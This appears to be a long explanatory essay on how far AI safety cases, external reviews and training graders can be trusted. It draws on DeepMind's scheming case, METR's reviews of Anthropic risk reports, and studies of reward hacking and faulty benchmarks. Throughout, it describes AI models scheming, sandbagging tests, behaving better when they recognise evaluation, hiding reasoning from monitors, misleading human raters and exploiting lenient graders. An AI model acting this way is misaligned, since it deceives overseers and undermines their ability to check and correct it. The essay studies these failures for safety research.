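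Missing conditions are harder to find because nobody has written them down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with a similar problem in ordinary software, where a program breaks an unstated rule about how it should work. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. A model could likewise find that a specification for sorting a shop's customer records doesn't define the order of two people named Smith, but only the shop can say whether it wants the older account first.

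Searching the software around the water tank can't reveal that the tank has no lid. An AI auditor could suggest that the engineers forgot about rain, and they could then check whether the tank has a lid. If the auditor suggests nothing else, they still don't know what share of their omissions it would have found.

An AI auditor can look for cases where a proposed definition of "serious harm" gives an absurd verdict, such as the poisoner with two sources. This would help people improve the definition, but they would have to agree on which verdicts are absurd, and a proof checker cannot settle that.

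## How far can a safety case reviewed by people be trusted?

Nobody has defined "does not cause serious harm" exactly enough for a computer to check, so a developer who wants to show that a model is safe has to argue it in ordinary language. A safety case sets out that argument so that other people can test each step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic now include them in their safety policies.

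### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with one overall claim, such as "this drone can safely fly in the current wind". The author splits it into smaller claims that together imply it, and keeps splitting until evidence can support each one directly. Here, the smaller claims might be that the wind is blowing at 20 kilometers an hour, supported by a weather station's reading, and that the drone stays under control in winds of up to 40, supported by flight tests.

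A defeater is a specific doubt that, if it holds, breaks one of these steps. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of unexpected turbulence at higher altitudes. Even if the weather station's readings and the flight test results are correct, the drone can still crash because the wind is stronger higher up. The safety case's author can narrow the claim to low flights, measure the wind at altitude, or leave the doubt open and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

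Much of a reviewer's job is to think of defeaters that the author missed. Gohar and colleagues surveyed 46 papers and found that safety engineers track defeaters inconsistently and often don't state why they dismissed one. Later reviewers then can't tell whether nobody thought of a doubt or somebody considered it and had a good answer.

### DeepMind's case about scheming

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and outsiders examined the case in detail a year later. The company claimed that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. This claim avoids the harder question of whether the model has such goals.

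DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness, meaning that the model knows enough about what it is and how people are watching it to act on that knowledge. DeepMind also argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If both claims are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming.

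DeepMind justifies requiring so much stealth by comparing the model with employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as good at hiding as those people. DeepMind cites expert opinion to justify requiring situational awareness. The evidence that Gemini lacks these abilities comes from tests on tasks that stand in for real sabotage.

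*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the outside review. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the overall claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns, so that nobody's opinion would influence the others. The reviewers then tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for reasons to believe it.

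The case never defines "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition: a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The case also contains no model of the system, so a reader can't tell whether the claim covers only the language model or also the tools and long-term memory that people might connect to it. "Internal deployment" could mean use by a few researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Search and Android.

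The most important objection is to the comparison with employees. DeepMind labels the evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. They also found counter-examples, in which people under ordinary oversight did enormous damage without hiding anything. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

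Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike's exceeds it, but DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harm as something that would "significantly harm humanity", and a computer outage might not qualify. Because the definition of severe harm is missing, it is unclear whether the best counter-example works.

Both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind's case is about scheming. But a scheming model could submit a change that looks like a careless engineer's mistake, and the CrowdStrike incident shows that such a change can get through. The model would still have to find a mistake that does great damage, and most careless mistakes don't.

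Barrett and colleagues judged how well DeepMind's tests support a claim by asking how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini does poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities those tasks test in real use. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

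This review is good evidence that a company's own experts can overlook, or at least fail to answer, an objection that outsiders find. The CrowdStrike outage made news around the world, so finding it took no inside knowledge. But the review doesn't show how often company reviewers miss such objections. The outsiders chose a public case that was unusually explicit about its argument, and most developers' reasoning is harder to examine. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, so some of the gaps they report, such as a missing hazard analysis, may be things DeepMind never meant to provide. No second team repeated the work, so nobody can estimate how many faults the six reviewers missed.

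### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that the catastrophic risks from its models are low, and it expects to issue them every three to six months. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of these arguments with access that DeepMind's reviewers did not have.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined the argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR rated the reasoning behind four central claims.

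| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating of the reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Significant issues | Mostly agreed |
| Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agreed |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
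| The model's limits make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Significant issues | Agreed |

The claim METR was uncertain about is important because an assessment that finds no bad goals is weak evidence if the model could have hidden them. METR worried that the model might recognize tests and behave better in them. Other testing had found minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment missed, and METR took this as a sign that more might remain undetected. It asked for closer study of both problems, and it wanted better evidence about the limits of the model's abilities than a small survey of Anthropic's staff. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said in its summary of the review (2026) that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

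An exchange between Anthropic and METR closely resembles the reasoning about old bugs. Anthropic tested how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic later told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR therefore worried slightly less about this ability but expected slightly more undiscovered problems in the report's other experiments.

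METR (2026) was harsher about the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. That section argued that the risk of a catastrophe from AI taking over research and development was very low. METR found that the section relied on a survey that had too few respondents and overly coarse answer options, and that the summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR asked for a larger survey with better questions, and for other measures that would give earlier warning. It accepted the section's conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone.

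METR also objected that AI could considerably speed up research well before it replaced the researchers. That objection remains in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which accounts for the changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

The speed of AI progress became the main issue in the August report. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of that speed through automation as an early warning. The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also called exceeding two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested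 that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR also studied research at the company for 11 weeks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that the pace on well-defined tasks had doubled and tentatively attributed about 80% of the increase to AI. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, slightly short of the threshold. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave total speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so the data don't show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's criticism is strongest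 on wording, because Anthropic's public sentence sounded more certain than the private analysis behind it.

A member of the public could not have made this correction from the published report. The public also cannot fully check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment as well as Anthropic's argument.

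The terms of a review affect how much readers can learn from its publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review of another part of the August report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But when a developer can veto a review, readers may see only the reviews it allowed. For the November reviews, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the redactions mattered to METR's findings.

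### Eleven months without filters

A safety case can also fail because it leaves out part of the system. The August report disclosed such a gap, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes it and quotes the report.

In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with filters to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and give feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so this traffic was never reviewed. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often without screening that could have stopped someone with bad intentions.

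Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent during the period for misuse. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. That judgment depends partly on how reliably Sonnet 5 detects misuse, since staff might not have read a dangerous conversation it missed.

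Anthropic also wrote that the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It raised its assessment of what the risk had been in February from very low to low, because the February report had not considered the feedback platforms. Finding one gap lowered confidence in the rest of what the same people had checked, as finding an old bug does in reviewed software. The size of the change is hard to judge because neither rating has a number attached.

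Some evidence already suggested that such failures cluster. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw on the same platforms to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its biological filters.

Someone reading the February report could have asked which traffic the filters did not cover, but only a person with access to Anthropic's systems could have answered. This is a practical reason for developers to give reviewers a model of the whole system, as Barrett and colleagues request. With a list meant to cover every way people reach an AI model, a reviewer can ask for evidence that the filters run on each one. But the list would not have helped if it had also left out the feedback platforms.

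### How an argument differs from a program

The crash in OpenBSD proved that the flaw was real. Some faults in safety cases are nearly as easy to confirm. For example, anyone with Anthropic's survey responses could recount them and find the missing answer. But the most important objections usually require judgment. People can agree on every fact about the CrowdStrike outage and still disagree about whether it refutes DeepMind's premise. METR downgraded or dropped several of its objections to the sabotage report after Anthropic privately gave it more information, so even the number of objections depended partly on how much the two sides talked.

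A program with a bug usually keeps working on other inputs. OpenBSD ran for 27 years with a flaw that only a very unusual message could trigger. But in an argument, one false premise can remove all support for the conclusion. If a conclusion depends on ten independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. A conclusion can still be true when a premise is false, so this doesn't mean there is a 40% chance of disaster. METR, for example, rejected the evidence in the February report but accepted the result. Even so, the result didn't deserve any trust until somebody found other evidence for it.

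A repair to OpenBSD's TCP code carries over to the next version, whereas a developer who reuses the structure of a safety case for a new model has to collect much of the evidence again. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the older model's good behavior to count in its favor. METR replied that the changes in scale and training were too large for that to provide much assurance. According to the August report, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of a new internal model because its most concrete tests no longer detected gains in ability.

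DeepMind's argument is especially likely to stop holding. It depends on the model lacking certain abilities, and Barrett and colleagues point out that some of these make a product more useful. A model that understands its own situation may be a better assistant, so DeepMind has a commercial reason to train away the weakness its safety case relies on. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state in the case what observation would invalidate it. Their review appeared in April 2026, ten months after the date of Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, so a developer that waited for such a review before each release would release very few models.

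Feakins and colleagues see a deeper mismatch with older industries. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because of decisions its engineers made while designing it, and testing is only one step. AI safety cases are mostly based on tests of a finished model. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could lead to "paper safety", where the document is used only to approve a decision somebody has already made. Their criticism applies less to faults like the missing filters, which came from how Anthropic ran its models. A better design process might also have overlooked those faults.

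### Do several lines of support help?

Someone who defends safety cases can object that a good one gives several separate reasons to believe a model is safe, rather than a single chain of premises, so one reason can fail and the others still hold.

METR's reviews give this view some support. In March, METR found significant issues in the reasoning behind three of Anthropic's four central claims. It was still able to accept the conclusion, partly because weeks of public use had provided evidence independent of Anthropic's tests and staff survey. That evidence was limited, since a few weeks without an incident mainly justify expecting a few more, and a model could wait longer than that for an opportunity.

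Separate lines of argument help less when they share assumptions. Suppose two arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time. But if half of each argument's risk comes from a shared assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, both are wrong about 5.3% of the time. The second argument then cuts the risk by less than half instead of by nine-tenths.

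DeepMind's case has two lines in this sense, because it would be enough for Gemini to lack either stealth or situational awareness. The CrowdStrike objection applies only to the premise that a scheming model needs stealth. Without that premise, DeepMind could still argue that a scheming model needs situational awareness and that Gemini lacks it. But the reviewers found only weak evidence that Gemini lacks it in real use, and a model could sandbag the tests for both abilities.

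The August report appears to have even more layers. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from many kinds of misalignment. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the report concedes that many of its other claims fail if the one about covert capabilities is wrong. A model that could conceal its reasoning might deceive both the people who test its goals and the monitors that check its work.

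Extra lines of support also don't address dangers that the case omits. Anthropic's report considers eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe. Mowshowitz objects that ruling out these eight is little evidence against the rest, because Anthropic built its defenses with the list in mind. The missing filters concerned a different kind of risk, but they fit this objection because no argument about how well they worked could apply to a platform where they did not run.

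Anthropic made some allowance for mistakes like these. After incidents in cybersecurity tests, it raised its misalignment risk rating from very low to low, though it said its arguments probably still supported "very low". Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues showed that doubt about an argument limits how low a risk it can establish. The higher rating was therefore reasonable even if Anthropic could not identify a faulty step in its arguments.

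### Can AI supply the defeaters?

An AI model could suggest defeaters that people may overlook, much as models now suggest bugs. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analyzes 171 AI-generated defeaters from a 2024 study by Viger and colleagues. The defeaters target two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beam.

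Each defeater was supposed to cover what was wrong, where in the case the problem lay, and why it mattered. One defeater was that the CERN case relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam losses and assumed its warnings would always be timely. Two safety experts scored each of the three parts as absent or unusable (0), generic (1), or specific and reasonable (2).

Rohlinger and colleagues measured the experts' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed rate of agreement with the rate that chance would produce:

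κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the "why" part of the cruise-control defeaters, the experts gave the same score in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%. Chance alone would have produced 57%, so kappa was −0.024. The highest kappa for any part of either safety case was 0.442, which is only moderate agreement.

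These numbers make the defeaters look worse than they were. Both experts gave most of the reasons the top score, and when most scores are the same, chance agreement is high and kappa tends to be low. One expert gave the top score to 55 of the 75 cruise-control reasons and the other to 50. The published totals imply that both gave it to the same 36 or 37. In the CERN case, both gave it to 49 or 50 of the 97 reasons. (The two groups add up to 172, one more than the stated total.) So each expert gave about 70% of the reasons the top score, but only about half received it from both.

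People can run a program to sort real bugs from false ones, but here the experts' judgment was the only test, and the experts often disagreed. The scores measured how specific and reasonable a defeater sounded, not whether it exposed a real fault in the cruise control or the collider's protection system, or how many faults the AI missed. Researchers could measure how many it misses by planting faults for it to find. Current models would probably do better than those of 2024, but if their defeaters are more convincing, experts could also find the wrong ones harder to dismiss.

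Rohlinger and colleagues tried to resolve the disagreement by training a program to score defeaters automatically. It matched the experts' labels well, averaging 0.84 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. But it learned from defeaters the two experts had agreed on, so at best it applies their shared judgment more consistently. If both experts misjudged the same kind of defeater, the program would probably make the same mistake.

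Anthropic's August report describes a more recent trial. The company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft of the misalignment section misrepresented or omitted anything. According to The Next Web, the model finished in 24 minutes. It wrote that the section was largely faithful but in one place more reassuring than the full record supported, partly because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed. It also criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an informative incident instead of describing it in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but released the report without addressing the first in more detail.

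DeepMind's outside reviewers needed four person-months, and they could not search the company's records. Comparing their review with Mythos 5's suggests that access to records may matter at least as much as time. But Mythos 5 was reviewing an assessment of Claude models, including itself, and it acknowledged this conflict of interest. Its criticisms are still useful because Anthropic's staff could check each one against the company's records, but its overall verdict that the section was faithful is harder to check.

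A good safety case used to be evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. But AI can now also write the safety case, and can produce a coherent one that nobody at the company understands. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues discuss this risk in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). They propose that whoever approves a system should have to explain the argument, predict how the system would behave, and say what would change their mind. They have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone who makes such decisions.

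## What happens when the grader used in training makes mistakes?

A fault in a grader used in training can change the AI system itself, unlike a fault in a safety case, which can mislead readers but leaves the system unchanged.

### How a grader shapes a model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. This reward model gives every answer a score, and a standard formula links the scores to the choices:

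P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The reward model predicts an even split when two answers have equal scores, and predicts that people will choose answer A 88% of the time when it scores two points higher than answer B. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers. People compare only a small sample of answers, and the reward model scores all the rest based on those comparisons. If people tend to pick the more confident of two answers, the reward model learns to reward confidence, and it does so in a huge number of answers that nobody reads.

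When a task has a checkable result, developers often use a program as the grader. It might compare the model's final number with an answer key or run tests on the model's code. For work that no program can score, another language model can compare the output with a reference answer or a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in such graders. They describe a popular training method in which the model attempts each task several times. The grader gives each attempt 1 or 0, and the algorithm compares it with the rest of the group:

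advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those with a positive advantage. If the grader accepts four of eight attempts, each of the four has an advantage of 1. If it accepts only one, that attempt has an advantage of about 2.6. The algorithm therefore reinforces an accepted attempt most strongly on tasks where the model nearly always fails, and it does so equally strongly if the grader accepted the attempt by mistake.

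### From a rare error to a habit

Training makes an output more likely each time it scores well, even if it scored well because of a fault in the grader. The OpenBSD bug was different, because ordinary traffic never made the strange message that triggers the crash any more likely.

Suppose a grader wrongly accepts one attempt in a thousand. The chance that a thousand independent attempts include at least one such error is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. For five thousand attempts it is over 99%. Attempts by one model are not fully independent, so a model that always takes the same approach may take more attempts to trigger the error, or may never trigger it.

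The effect of the mistake depends on how often the model solves the task. If ten of the thousand attempts solve it, the wrongly accepted attempt is one of eleven that training reinforces, but if none do, it is the only one. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score through a fault in the grader instead of doing the task, and the risk is greatest on tasks the model can't yet do.

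Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added faults to an accurate grader to test how errors spread. Their models had to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the grader made random mistakes, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as good as without the mistakes. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", a model learned to open with that word and mostly went on to solve the problem correctly. Before long nearly every attempt earned full marks, so the model had nothing left to learn from and stopped improving. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and make up the result of running it. Gupta and Joshi report that this model ended up solving 0.6% of the problems, against 85.6% for a model trained with the accurate grader.

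The two words had such different effects because they appeared in different kinds of answers. Answers that opened with "Certainly" tended to be right, while answers with code tended to be wrong. Egashira and colleagues found that a rare trigger could spread if it appeared in right answers, but usually faded if it appeared in wrong ones, because correct answers spread faster. A grader error that affects one attempt in a thousand may therefore disappear without anyone fixing it.

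A lower error rate doesn't guarantee a better result either. In another experiment, the grader accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. A stricter version accepted errors in only one direction. It made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, probably because the model learned to err consistently in that direction.

Wrongly rejecting good answers did less damage. When the grader rejected every correct answer written in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving. Another kept writing in English but added repetitive words that confused the language detector. Rejections are more serious when they cover a whole subject, because the model then gets no useful signal on that subject.

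For purely random errors, Gupta and Joshi give a simple measure of how much of the training signal survives:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

A grader that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has a J of 0.7, so the model learns at roughly 70% of the normal rate. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. In one study in the survey, the grader's verdict was flipped on 40% of the questions. That made J only 0.2, yet the model reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without the errors.

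Outside such controlled tests, the errors are rarely random. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language-model judge tended to approve answers that began like careful reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". *Gaia2* (2026) reports that an AI agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the model judging them. The developers stopped this by adding a check on style.

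Some real faults are harmless. One set of programming tests was lax enough to raise the training reward by about 8 points, but the model's accuracy on other problems hardly changed. The tests accepted some wrong programs without giving the model a trick it could learn. This supports the survey's main conclusion that how often an error occurs matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger it. The evidence is narrow, though, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

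### Is judging easier than producing?

Developers who use human graders assume that the graders can recognize good work even if they couldn't have produced it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike defends this assumption with the example of bugs in a large program. People are poor at finding these bugs, but they can much more easily check a possible bug that a second model points out.

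Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, has made the general claim that "verification is easier than generation". Alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes it in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. His example is writing a program that eventually stops. This is trivial, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Wentworth thinks people believe the general claim because they think of problems such as guessing a password, which they remember because the answers are easy to check.

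A commenter replied that a buyer can reject work that is hard to check. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one that is 6.0000001 inches, you can ask for a taller one. If you ask for a program that stops and can't tell whether the one you get does, you can send it back. Wentworth answered that this fails when the seller is trying to fool you, because the work will then look fine when it isn't. Wentworth also argued that writing secure software is easier than verifying that somebody else's software is secure.

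The commenter largely agreed, but pointed out that while it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, it is usually easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. The bugs found in 2026 support this distinction. If AI systems make such claims, people only have to confirm them. Another commenter objected that people could go on forever fixing the problems an AI points out, without ever having grounds to believe that none are left.

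*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) applies the argument to household goods. A buyer can see at once that a chair holds a person's weight, but may not notice for months that the chair and desk put the neck at a bad angle, and even then it takes some thought to connect a sore neck with the furniture. Someone who delegates work without knowing what to look for will get something that is bad in ways they overlook. Critics objected that Christiano claims only that judging is *easier* than producing, and that a buyer who misses the problem with the desk still couldn't have built a better one. Wentworth replied that the comparison doesn't matter if people's survival depends on even one property of an AI system that is too hard for them to check.

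The old bugs support each side on a different point. Experts could read OpenBSD's code for 27 years and didn't notice the flaw, so Wentworth is right that people can approve work with a serious fault in it. But once someone had explained the flaw and supplied an input that crashed the machine, it was easy to confirm. The bugs give little support to the idea that producing work is easier than checking it, since skilled programmers wrote the flawed code.

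This is mostly bad news for RLHF. In its basic form, raters comparing two answers have to notice mistakes unaided, which is harder than confirming them. The bugs suggest that raters would do better if something pointed out possible mistakes for them to confirm.

A list of confirmed flaws leaves out any that nobody managed to confirm, so it makes confirming look easier than it is. Most of the showcased flaws also came with a crash, and flaws without one can be hard to confirm, as the AI-generated defeaters were. Confirming also takes time, and a training run needs a great many verdicts.

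### When people do the grading

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions and write programs, then asked people to judge the results. Models trained with the usual imperfect reward learned to persuade people even when their answers or programs were wrong. The researchers repeated the training with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct or the program passed all its tests. The models' work became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly, and in some cases fell. The models had learned to answer the questions correctly but not to explain their answers well, so many people said they were unsure.

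People's approval was therefore a poor guide to accuracy under both rewards. Harmful persuasion was less common under the accurate reward, but that reward required an answer key, and developers want human graders mainly for work that doesn't have one.

To help human graders, OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to point out problems in AI-written code, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review the code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as "flawless", mostly in tasks that did not involve code. Training on these undetected rating mistakes taught ChatGPT that the faulty answers were good.

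CriticGPT also made up bugs, which could mislead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones. The old bugs are also a reason to divide the work this way, with a model finding possible faults and a person confirming them. Two years later, researchers were using much stronger models in the same way to check the tests and answer keys themselves.

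### Tests and answers that experts had checked

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports. A model has to fix the bug without seeing the tests that will grade its work. OpenAI chose the 500 in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three expert programmers had independently reviewed each candidate to remove unfair tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that many unfair tasks remained in the benchmark. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 tries. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests passed only if the fix included a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%,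 the tests checked for features that the description didn't include.

OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because they were hard to pass, so they were far from typical. If all the other tasks were sound, about 16% of the whole set would be faulty. That is still a lot, given that three experts had approved each task. People carried out this audit, but they used a model's repeated failures to decide which tasks to check.

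The same faults can reward models for the wrong reasons. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Training with a grader like this would teach a model to guess the tests' unstated requirements.

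*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) explains that developers can use the same kind of task both to measure a model and to train it. A grading fault that distorts a benchmark score can therefore also affect what a model learns in training.

Answer keys written by experts contain mistakes too. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists supplied 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would take a leading expert about a day or less. At first the organizers thought that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several wrong, but when they checked with the experts, the mistakes turned out to be in the experts' solutions. With the corrected key, the model got 49 of the 50 right.

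Training a model on the original key would have penalized correct answers to those problems and rewarded repeating the experts' mistakes. The organizers rechecked a problem only when the model disagreed with the key, so a mistake shared by the model and the expert would have counted as a correct answer.

### Sending AI to look for faulty graders

After the February audit, OpenAI recommended a newer set of tasks called SWE-Bench Pro. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice. An automated filter had flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then ran tests and inspected the code for each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. They judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Engineers who reviewed the same 286 tasks judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

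The agents and engineers differed most on tests that let incomplete work pass. Engineers saw this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in only 4.1%. In training, tests that accept bad work are usually more dangerous than tests that reject good work, so the AI review was weakest on the faults that developers would most need it to catch. Neither figure covers the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

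Other researchers have looked for lenient graders by having an AI try to cheat them. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models to write wrong fixes that would still pass the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then compared each fix's behavior with that of the official fix. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports a larger search, in which three leading models tried to cheat on tasks that agents carry out on the command line. The audit in *Veritas* (2026) relied partly on an AI agent that read a grader's code and wrote answers to test it.

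| Audit | Tasks checked | Faulty | What counted as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan, with an older model | 49 | 22.4% | Tests pass a fix that behaves differently from the official one |
| Rajan, with a newer model | 49 | 57.8% | The same (average of three runs) |
| *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening* | 1,860 | 22% | A model passed by cheating |
| *Veritas*, DeepSWE tasks | 106 | 34% | Full marks for the official fix with one piece missing |
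| *Veritas*, MCP-Atlas tasks | 500 | 14% | A model judge changes its verdict on identical input |

The shares measure different things, so they can't be combined into a general fault rate. Rajan's figures are also too high as a measure of faults, because a fix can behave differently from the official one and still be acceptable. They fall to 8.2% and 21.8% if we count only differences on cases that the bug report describes. The newer model also saw part of the official fix, and its share dropped from 57.8% to 32% when that part was removed.

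Even so, the two models' results show that a clean audit can be weak evidence that a task is sound. The newer model passed the tests by cheating on 35 of the 49 tasks in at least one of its three runs, and the older model did so on 11. By Rajan's definition, the older model's detection rate was at most 31%. A developer who had relied on it to audit the tasks would have trained on many with faults that a better model could exploit.

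Rajan also found that 9 of 112 DeepSWE tasks could be exploited, using a single attack in each of two settings. But when nobody asked the models to cheat, AI reviewers confirmed only 12 of 1,344 passing submissions (0.9%) from five of the highest-scoring models as wrong. Faults that a model could exploit are much more common than faults it does exploit. Both numbers are minimums, and training pushes a model to use more of the faults available to it.

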